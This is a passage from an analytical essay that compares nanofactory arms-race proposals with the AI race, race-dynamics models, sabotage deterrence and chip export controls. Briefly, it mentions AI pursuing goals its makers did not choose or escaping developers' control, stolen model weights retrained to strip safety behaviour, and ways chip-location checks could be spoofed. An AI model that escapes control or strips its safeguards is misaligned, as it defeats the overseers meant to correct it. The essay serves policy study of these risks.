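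Prisco's main reason was political. The owner of a design could force a community to submit to an aggressor or to an "overreaching central authority" by withdrawing its licence. A town that made its own energy and basic goods from free designs would be much harder to blackmail. He made the same argument for solar power, which a country can produce without depending on foreign suppliers.

Free designs would not protect a community that had only CRN's restricted nanofactories. Nobody could withdraw the chemist's licence to her own water filter, but the administration could refuse to sign the file, and a government could mark it as forbidden. Prisco's proposal therefore needs either factories that build without permission or a guarantee that nobody can cancel certain designs. Factory makers could permanently store a few hundred essential designs in every machine, including filters, clothing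 and simple tools. The administration would still control new and dangerous products, but it could not force a town to obey by withholding these essentials. However, if a stored design turned out to be faulty, nobody could remove that design remotely.

Cascio argued that open development could also make people safer. He pointed out that researchers had found a treatment for SARS after the virus's genome became openly available. In reply, the founders compared openness with a partly closed system, in which governments outlaw open-source designs but people can still get illicit nanofactories. They thought openness would add little danger to such a system and would certainly improve people's ability to respond. This comparison assumes that illicit machines already exist. If restrictions kept people from getting them, publishing every detail of a nanofactory could make things considerably worse.

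### How the founders changed their minds

In 2008, Treder conceded that CRN might be wrong to favour top-down solutions and that networked ones might even be necessary. He still defended worldwide restrictions, so his doubts were mainly about who should apply them. In a network, several independent groups might review designs, and each factory would accept a design only if three of them approved it. No single administrator could then ban a product such as a water filter, but the groups would still need common standards and a way to expel a corrupt reviewer.

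Phoenix changed his mind more clearly. According to the notes from his 2014 conversation with GiveWell, he reversed his previous position and judged public work by academics and hobbyists safer than a secret government project. He reasoned that the public route would have no military component, would be more gradual, and would be less likely to give one country a dangerous lead.

He thought a secret project might take as few as ten years. It would not need the top physicists and chemists, so outsiders could no longer rely on the warning sign he had once suggested, a sudden silence from a country's best researchers. He expected most progress in public research to come from self-assembling DNA. Early tools might handle billions of molecules a second and remain at that stage for five to ten years. At ten billion DNA units a second, making one gram of product would take nearly 6,000 years, so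 society would have some time to adjust.

He did not want anyone to rely on his judgement alone. He suggested that a private funder bring together experts to check whether a secret government project would probably lead to a devastating war, and whether the technology was too dangerous even for the public route. If the experts approved that route, the funder could hire a few scientists to design cheap tools and projects for hobby groups. His model was RepRap, a project begun in 2005 to make a 3D printer that could print its own plastic parts.

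The reversal counts against only some of what CRN had recommended in 2003. Phoenix compared the public route with a national project, not with the international programme. Two of his three reasons do not apply to an international programme, which might have no military purpose and would give no single country a lead. His third reason, that gradual development is safer, does apply, because CRN had wanted a programme that moved fast enough to beat everyone else. He also accepted that a large community could work on molecular tools before any administration existed, which is hard to reconcile with CRN's fear of having more than one project.

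He did not concede that unrestricted nanofactories would be safe, and he still feared arms races and surprise attacks. The hobbyists would lack the resources and coordination to build a nanofactory soon, but a government could take their published results and finish the work in secret. If the public route eventually succeeded, thousands of people in many countries would understand the technology, and an administration would have to win their cooperation because it could no longer keep the knowledge from them.

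GiveWell did not endorse either route when it reviewed the subject in June 2015. Its researchers were highly uncertain whether faster progress would do more good than harm. They were also unsure that policy research would be effective while experts disagreed about whether a nanofactory was possible.

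## The nanofactory race and the AI race compared

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud wrote that advanced artificial intelligence alone might lead to "essentially the same dilemmas" as a nanotechnology arms race, even if nobody could ever build molecular machines. He was one of the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), by which he meant systems that could take a person's place in almost any industrial or military task, from running a mine to planning a battle. These systems would not have to be conscious.

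Gubrud thought that people, more than materials or technology, had limited weapons production during the Cold War. Engineers and factory workers got tired, made mistakes and went home at night, and they resisted being drawn into senseless wars. AGI would remove these limits. Educating a human engineer takes about twenty years, but a government could make as many copies of an artificial one as it could build computers to run. If AI systems also ran the mines and factories, the whole industrial system could in principle build another like itself. It would copy itself much more slowly than a nanofactory would, but he still expected it to go well beyond anything in history.

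He also thought the order of arrival mattered. If nanofactories came first, people might have time to understand self-copying industry. If AGI came first, it could speed up the design of nanofactories and their weapons, and the change might be too fast to control. His paper suggests one reason AI is now far ahead: he expected nanotechnology research to need "immediate payoffs" unless a military threat justified a larger budget. AI companies found such payoffs by selling each better model, while the nanofactory's advocates never had a comparable product.

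### How suddenly capability could grow

CRN expected sudden growth because nanofactories would build nanofactories. The equivalent for AI would be systems that do AI research and produce better systems, which then do the research faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this an "intelligence recursion" if it needs no human researchers.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models such a period with figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Progress accelerates, so the first half of the gain on Gan's capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A rival on the same path but four months behind would not have reached the halfway point when the leader finished.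 These figures are assumptions, but they illustrate how a lead of a few months could matter as much as Phoenix and Treder expected it to with nanofactories.

Without this acceleration, a lead of a few months matters much less. Gan assumes that compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, doubles every six months. A six-month lead would then give the leader twice as much compute as its rival. A nanofactory that doubles every day would give the same advantage with a lead of one day.

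In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the American law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would keep accelerating. They point out that each further improvement in AI models has needed a larger increase in resources than the last, and they expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to become the bottlenecks. A power shortage would slow the doubling of nanofactories in much the same way. In either race, though, the leader might gain enough to disarm its rivals before reaching such a limit.

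### Less care under competition

CRN worried mainly about what people would do with nanofactories that worked as intended. Writers on AI also fear that a system more capable than its makers will pursue goals they did not choose. This makes haste more dangerous, because a developer that wins the race by skipping precautions can cause a disaster even if nobody misuses the system.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this fear into a simple mathematical model. In it, *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

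Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Teams don't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but when *e* is 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by *ε*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If this is more than 1, teams take full precautions. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity rises. It is also lower when *μ* is small, because skill then matters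 less and taking risks matters more.

The table applies the model's formulas with *μ* set at 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge increases the risk in every row of the table. When all capabilities are public, the leading team can be careful and still win only if it is well ahead, so it cuts corners when a rival is close. In the nanofactory argument, the danger came instead from not knowing a rival's progress. The two results are compatible because the teams in the model can hurry but cannot attack each other. Together, they make it hard to say whether AI developers should reveal more about their progress.

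Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two identical rivals, each deciding when to deploy AGI. Waiting gives safety research more time but lets the other side go first. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains that a catastrophe would harm the leader and the follower equally. The loss, however large, therefore cancels out when a country compares going first with going second, but it still counts when the country decides whether AGI is worth deploying at all. If the loss is large enough, there is a "Suicide Region" in which both sides race even though they expect to end up worse off.

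Tan's model treats the rate of safety research as fixed. The 2026 paper proposes a voluntary fund that would use money from the gains of the race to speed up safety research. With enough money, the Suicide Region would disappear. A government that thought it was about to lose might still refuse to contribute.

In Gan's model, three companies divide their compute between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. A company that speeds up is more likely to win the commercial prize but bears only part of the added danger, because a catastrophe would also destroy its competitors' businesses. If the companies race, they finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much compute they put into capability research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 6 per cent.

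The 75 per cent is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project. If racing carries a 25 per cent risk instead, the common rule cuts it to about 4 per cent. The comparison between one company's restraint and a common rule is more informative than either number. If one company alone slows to the common rule's pace, the other two reduce capability research from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it covered all three companies. On these assumptions, CRN was right to doubt separate efforts, though one developer's restraint still reduces the risk somewhat.

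The companies would also slow down if each immediately published all its findings on capability, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. Publishing nanofactory research might also have kept any government from gaining a long lead, but it would have helped anyone who wanted an unrestricted machine.

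### A decisive lead and deterrence by sabotage

Gubrud expected the fear that a rival might gain a decisive lead to drive an arms race, and Hendrycks and colleagues start from the same fear. They consider superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, and propose a form of deterrence called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power expects devastating retaliation if it attacks.

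Under MAIM, a country that saw a rival about to gain dominance would sabotage the rival's AI project. It might begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Since each country expects the other to do this, neither tries to get superintelligence alone. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that such attacks are feasible because the most advanced AI needs data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

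Phoenix had described a similar possibility to GiveWell in 2014. He thought one of the dangers of nanofactories was that one country might devastate another's technology base, or impose intrusive surveillance on it, to stop it from developing them. He also doubted that governments could rely on anything like mutual assured destruction, because nanofactories would produce so many new kinds of attack and defence so quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the temptation to attack would exist anyway, and they want to make it less dangerous by having governments give warnings, agree on inspections and begin with small acts of sabotage.

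MAIM fits badly with the Cold War idea of crisis stability, because it depends on a first strike being effective. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that it is a form of pre-emption and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. The hope is that an attack on a data centre would stay limited, since the victim would lose an AI project and not a city, but that depends on how the victim responds.

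In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stay limited. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, so their threat of sabotage would not be credible. Sabotage might also fail, because a government could rebuild its data centres or move the work elsewhere. AI also improves in small steps, none of which may seem worth a war, whereas a nuclear launch is obvious.

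Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully autonomous AI research would be a clear enough line, and that governments can also deter attacks without saying exactly what they would punish. Their example is the American electricity grid, which no enemy has shut down with a cyberattack even though the United States has never specified how much damage would bring a nuclear response. The line may be less clear than they suggest. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the work of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of self-accelerating research. If people's share of the work shrinks a little each month, foreign spies will find it hard to tell when it reaches zero.

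David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, has argued that autonomous research could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before anybody could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years. This resembles the disagreement about the nanofactory's doubling time. In both cases, a shorter timescale would leave governments less time to negotiate.

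The best objection to MAIM as a deterrent comes from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND. They argue that a country threatened with sabotage would lose its AI programme by stopping it, just as it would if the programme were sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the country would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missiles could stop them. MAIM would then keep working only if governments deliberately left their most valuable projects vulnerable to sabotage.

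Other writers doubt that governments would attack at all. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over something that looks harmless. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. But an unjustified fear can still make a government quick to attack in a crisis. Taiwan adds to this danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States could already fight over it.

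Stability could also rest on something other than fear of sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and reassurance. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make itself resilient to whatever AI a rival builds, without trying to win the race or slow it. Resilience threatens nobody, but it would give little protection against an AI that escapes its developers' control.

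### Secrecy and the spread of knowledge

CRN feared that a government could hide a nanofactory project until it was too late for others to respond. AI has developed much more openly, mostly at companies that want customers to know what their models can do. The largest AI data centres are also hard to hide, as a military site full of nanofactories would be.

A government can see the buildings without knowing what the models inside can do. Rendall and colleagues write that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often wrong, so two countries could each believe they were ahead. Phoenix and Treder had worried that nobody could infer a country's future nanofactory-built arsenal from its current one. Although AI is easier to find than nanofactories, both make a rival's strength hard to judge.

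The two races differ more in how long a lead lasts. Arbel and Tokson describe knowledge of AI as "leaky". In 2017, Google published the design of the transformer, the basis of today's language models, and OpenAI later used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that uses extra computation to reason before it answers. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

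Companies can also train their models on a competitor's answers, a method called distillation. The American company Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

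All this supports Phoenix and Treder's belief that a second project would be easier than the first, since DeepSeek's engineers already knew that a reasoning model would work. It also supports CRN's doubts that secrecy can control a technology in the long term. But it counts against the expectation that whoever came first would soon dominate everyone else, since American companies have led for years and their rivals have kept up well enough to compete.

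Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the decisive moment has not come yet, since no company has handed all its research over to AI. Nothing so far refutes this, but the record does show that a technology with large military uses can develop for years through products, competition and imitation before reaching such a point. CRN gave this possibility little attention in its early writing. Phoenix came closer to it in 2014, when he preferred gradual public development to a secret government project.

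### Whether AI competition is an arms race

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI has uses throughout the economy and is not a particular weapon. Countries can still have an arms race in AI's military uses.

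Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that AI competition is not a race at all, because it has no finish line. American politicians often compare it to the race to the Moon, which ended when astronauts landed there. In AI, a country that builds a better military system gets only a temporary advantage, because its rivals then copy the system or invent something else. To make the advantage permanent, the country would have to conquer its rivals, destroy their ability to do AI research or frighten them into lasting submission. Arbel and Tokson think that politicians who want this should say so, and that the rest should stop talking about winning.

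They also think going faster can help competitors. If knowledge leaks within months, the leader pays for the hardest research and its competitors get much of the benefit. They accept that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, but those leads depend on factories and practical skills that are hard to copy. AI methods spread through papers, products and employees who change jobs.

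The commercial prize may also be smaller than it looks. Social networks become more useful as more people join, which makes them hard to leave. AI models have little of this effect, so customers can switch to one that is cheaper, faster or more reliable. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) compares the AI race to a pentathlon, in which a country must do well at several things, and argues that the value of AI will depend on how much of the benefit remains after accidents, misuse and social disruption.

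Arbel and Tokson's last argument is that talk of a race can create one. A government that hurries because it fears a rival gives the rival a reason to hurry, which seems to confirm the fear. Belief in a race also affects domestic policy. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people want. If the race is partly imaginary, the United States is accepting the danger of imperfect alignment for very little benefit.

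China's behaviour gives this some support. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, American policy could start the race it is meant to win. CRN's warnings about a decisive lead carried a similar risk, because a government that believed them might have started a nanofactory project before anyone else had thought of it.

The case against the word "race" is strong as a criticism of American policy, but parts of it don't apply to the dangers that Gubrud and Hendrycks describe. The nuclear arms race had no finish line either, and Gubrud expected a nanofactory race to continue after the competitors had run out of materials. Arbel and Tokson also respond to the prospect of self-improving AI, saying that competitors will catch up once their own systems begin improving themselves. The rival catches up in Gubrud's race too, but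 the danger comes in the interval before it does.

Companies compete for a lasting prize even though there isn't one. In Gan's model, they hurry because each believes that arriving earlier improves its chances, and they would hurry even if no government mentioned China. "Arms race" is therefore a poor name for most of what AI companies do, but they can still take too little care, for the reasons Armstrong and colleagues described.

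### Whether CRN influenced the work on AI

Nick Bostrom is the clearest link between CRN and this work. He joined CRN's task force in 2005 and edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Milan Ćirković in 2008. That book included Phoenix and Treder's *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* and a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI. In 2013, Bostrom helped write *Racing to the Precipice*.

The paper by Armstrong and colleagues has seven references, including Yudkowsky's chapter from the 2008 book, but none is about nanotechnology. Bostrom knew CRN's argument about arms races, and it may have affected his thinking, but the paper contains no evidence that it did. Another documented contact came too late to influence the paper. Nick Beckstead, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, took part in the conversation between GiveWell and Phoenix in August 2014, ten months after the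 paper appeared.

The AI researchers who popularized the term "artificial general intelligence" in the 2000s came up with it independently and learned of Gubrud's earlier use afterwards, so the term is not evidence of influence either. In the recent literature, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2024 essay by Drexler for the idea that abundance could reduce conflict. This shows that one of the founders of molecular manufacturing now writes about AI, but it has nothing to do with CRN.

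Most of the resemblance probably comes from nuclear strategy. Gubrud took his two kinds of stability from the Cold War, and Hendrycks and colleagues openly adapted mutual assured destruction. Hatz found researchers using nuclear history to think about secrecy, deterrence and international control of AI, all of which CRN had also discussed. Gan draws on separate economic work about companies racing for patents. People who apply the same theory to an imagined technology that gives its first owner a large advantage are likely to reach similar conclusions. CRN came before most of the work on an AI race, but the available documents don't show that CRN caused any of that work.

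### The White House accord of 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and an independent board committee provide further checks. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

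The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. It covers no Chinese company.

Gan mainly criticises the accord for not limiting speed. In the model, each company gains as much as before from getting ahead, so the race continues at the same pace. Even so, if every company raised the share of its compute that it uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. It would fall further if the companies did not respond by speeding up their other research. With the same safety work and a common limit on speed, the risk would be about 4 per cent. Gan does not measure how well the auditors would do their job, so the accord could achieve more than the model predicts if they persuaded a company to hold back a dangerous model.

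A law that made the accord's steps compulsory would not slow the race either, because each company could still choose its own speed. Gan expects the companies to break a voluntary promise to go slower, so slowing the race would require a speed limit that binds all of them.

Even under a binding limit, each company would have a reason to cheat. If all of them slowed down equally, one that secretly sped up would improve its chances of winning, so the others would need a way to detect it. Competition law is another obstacle because it restricts agreements between rival companies, and even the accord's regular meetings may raise concerns. Gan would distinguish agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that exempting agreements on safety and pace from the law would be harmless.

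CRN wanted an international administration in place before the first nanofactory existed. The companies and governments now trying to make AI safer already have systems in use, so they know much more about what they are trying to control than CRN's administrators would have. They also have more to lose by agreeing to a limit. Gubrud had warned that arms control is easiest to arrange before a confrontation begins, when the public is least worried and few people are asking for it.

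## Nanofactory control and limits on AI computing power compared

CRN wanted to control nanofactories so that governments would not have to track down every weapon a nanofactory might make. In AI, the nearest equivalent to the nanofactory is the chip. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, and a government that can count, withhold or switch off those chips has some control over who builds AI and how quickly. Researchers call this approach compute governance.

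### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy and send anywhere. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are physical objects, and in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues gave four reasons why this makes them a good point of control.

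Large concentrations of chips are detectable because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Data centres like the one that trained GPT-4 probably had a capacity of more than 100 megawatts, and only about 140 of that size existed in 2023. Chips are also excludable, because their owner can disconnect other users, and quantifiable, because inspectors can count them and look up their speed. Their supply chain is very concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

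A small nanofactory would lack the first of these properties, and any nanofactory would lack the last because it could make another from common elements. AI chips are more like uranium in this respect. Hatz describes several proposals that treat chips like fissile material, the ingredient that nuclear inspectors monitor because bomb designs are so hard to contain.

Sastry and colleagues did not think compute governance would be enough by itself, because a specialised military model might be dangerous even if it needed few chips. They also wanted governments to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy.

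### Controls in force and under discussion

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The limits have changed several times. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a fairly powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers.

Smugglers evade the controls on a large scale, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025 to make smuggling harder, would require exporters to have a way to check where their chips are, such as inspections, statements from the buyer or signals from the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called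 the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's own representatives had told him they could do it.

In the signal method, a server sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it signed with a secret key. Since nothing travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between them. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 17 milliseconds to go there and back. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, it cannot be in Shenzhen. A slow answer shows much less about the chip's location, because networks are often slow.

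One weakness of this check is that each chip has to hold a secret key, whereas CRN's signature lock put only a public key in each factory. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could have a computer in Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen. However, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys, unless all the chips shared a flaw.

In November 2026, lawmakers were considering adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence act. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Laiba Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, found two faults in the version that a House committee passed in March. Inspections are only one of about four acceptable methods, and the bill calls them "periodic", which would let a smuggler prepare for them. The government would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. Both complaints seem fair, though officials could choose random inspections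 and act sooner.

Nvidia has started doing some of this voluntarily. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the company will make certain foreign cloud providers use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips for American government audits.

Other controls, still mostly research proposals, would go into the hardware. Sastry and colleagues discuss limiting the connections between chips, so that people could use them in small numbers but not link thousands for training. They also discuss remote enforcement, and a system that requires several parties to agree before a large training run can start. This last idea resembles the threshold signature that could protect CRN's approval system from one corrupt official.

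Laws already use compute to decide which models need extra care. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, says that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations over a model's entire training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. Developers may still build models that cross these thresholds, but they take on duties such as safety reports.

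A treaty could go further and forbid large training runs. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft that would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of even fairly small groups of chips. It would also restrict research into better training methods, since better methods would let people build dangerous models without exceeding the cap. No government has adopted the draft.

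### The two schemes side by side

| Function | CRN's restricted nanofactory | AI chips in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Every factory reports to a central controller | No international register; Nvidia's software identifies chips at some foreign providers |
| Location | A physical cable shows where the factory is | Nvidia's software covers some foreign providers; the American bill would cover exported advanced chips |
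| Permission before use | Required for every product | Export licences for some sales, but no permission for each computing job |
| Remote disabling | The controller can switch off one factory or a whole model | A research proposal; Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch |
| Approval of outputs | An authority signs each design | Safety duties for developers of the largest models, but no signature on each model |
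| International inspection | A worldwide administration | None; American officials audit some foreign buyers |

CRN's scheme is stricter in every row. The chip measures are also national, while CRN thought only a worldwide system would work. National measures can work for the United States for now because so much of the supply chain is in its own or its allies' territory. If China could mass-produce equally good chips, American rules would cover only part of the world's supply, like the patchwork Phoenix warned about.

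### Chips, trained models and copying

Unlike a chip, an unrestricted nanofactory could make copies of itself. If smugglers divert 10,000 chips from a stock of a million, they will have at most 10,000 a year later, whereas diverted nanofactories could keep multiplying. A control system that stops 99 per cent of diversion would therefore work quite well for chips but be useless for nanofactories.

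A trained model, however, can be copied like any other file, because its abilities are in its weights, the numbers that training produces. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 13 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. The owner would still have the original, and the thief could pass copies on to others.

Running the copy takes much less equipment than training the model did. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which fit into two servers, have enough memory to hold a terabyte of weights. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that governments cannot rely on controlling how people use AI, because that would mean watching a huge number of small computers. They say governments should also pay attention to training, which happens in far fewer places.

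Model weights are more like an unrestricted nanofactory than chips are. Once a stolen or openly released model is circulating, nobody can recall it. Anyone with a copy can also retrain it in private to remove its safety behaviour, which Sastry and colleagues note can be cheap. Unlike CRN's connected factory, a model on a disconnected server does not report tampering.

Unlike a copied nanofactory, which would bring new manufacturing capacity with it, a copied AI model still needs chips to run on. A thief could run a stolen model on a few servers, but running enough copies to replace a large research staff, as Gubrud imagined, might take a data centre. Chip controls can therefore limit how much work a model does even after it is stolen.

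*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) called the usual assumptions behind compute governance the "Big Compute" paradigm. One assumption was that companies would not give away the weights of their best models, because doing so would be "financial suicide". But DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025, so a control system that depends on companies keeping their weights private can fail even if nobody steals them.

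### What a chip's work reveals

The controller of a restricted nanofactory can identify a product before the factory makes it, though it may misjudge how dangerous the product is. Regulators have less information about how chips are used. Training a chatbot, searching for a new drug and designing a weapon can all involve the same multiplications, and regulators can't tell from a chip's power use and location which task it is performing.

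In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every job their chips run, including its type, user, model and data. The companies would then sort the jobs and publish the share that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts this share from 66 to 20 per cent and uses 51 per cent of its compute to serve customers.

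The companies would have an incentive to mislabel research as something else. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method could not withstand this, but think that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If they mean 6 per cent of all compute, a company with a 20 per cent allowance could use 26 per cent, which is nearly a third more than it had agreed to but still a large reduction from 66 per cent.

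Better auditing is also more intrusive. Auditors who can tell safety research from capability research will learn much about a company's methods, and the logs may contain customers' private data. CRN's controller would have had a similar power over households. Limits on AI computing power mostly affect large companies, so they are easier to accept as long as regulators exclude small users.

Legal thresholds avoid most of this intrusion because they are based on the number of operations a computing job uses, not its purpose. They rest on the assumption that a dangerous general-purpose model needs a lot of operations, which is becoming less true every year.

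### Falling compute needs

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given level of capability is falling. They combined the test scores of 179 models into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* according to

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures the quality of the training methods. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. If capability stays the same, the compute needed falls each year by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

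This estimate is very uncertain. Results for individual LLaMA families ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold yearly gain, and another way of choosing the leading models gave a central estimate of nine. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a lower figure of 3.2, based on the falling price of running openly available models.

The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. The last column shows how many H100 chips could train it in 90 days at the sixfold rate. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the calculation assumes that training uses 40 per cent of that.

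| Years from now | Operations at 3.2 times a year | At 6 times | At 9 times | H100 chips needed at 6 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 890 |
| 3 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²³ | 150 |

Including cooling, 32,000 H100s would draw about 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide. The 890 chips needed two years later would draw little more than one megawatt and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. They would mostly lack detectability, the first of the four properties.

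This makes the smugglers' 10,000 chips look more dangerous. The chips would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A year later, with better methods, they could train an equally capable model in about 48 days. At the sixfold rate, the effective computing power of a fixed stock of chips doubles about every four and a half months. This is much slower than a nanofactory's one-day doubling time, but a regulator who considers only the number of missing chips will still underestimate what they can do.

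The table probably exaggerates how much a small, hidden project would gain, because Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that the gains are the same at every scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an analysis of a roughly 7,000-fold improvement in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Methods that work better at large scale accounted for a factor of 2,700, and everything else for a factor of about 2.6. Someone with a few hundred chips might therefore benefit little from an advance that saves a large company a lot of money.

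### Kaplan's figures

In December 2026, there was evidence that some of the best models were already below the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year were below it, including some that advanced the state of the art. He thought a developer might be able to stay among the leaders without ever exceeding the threshold in a single training run.

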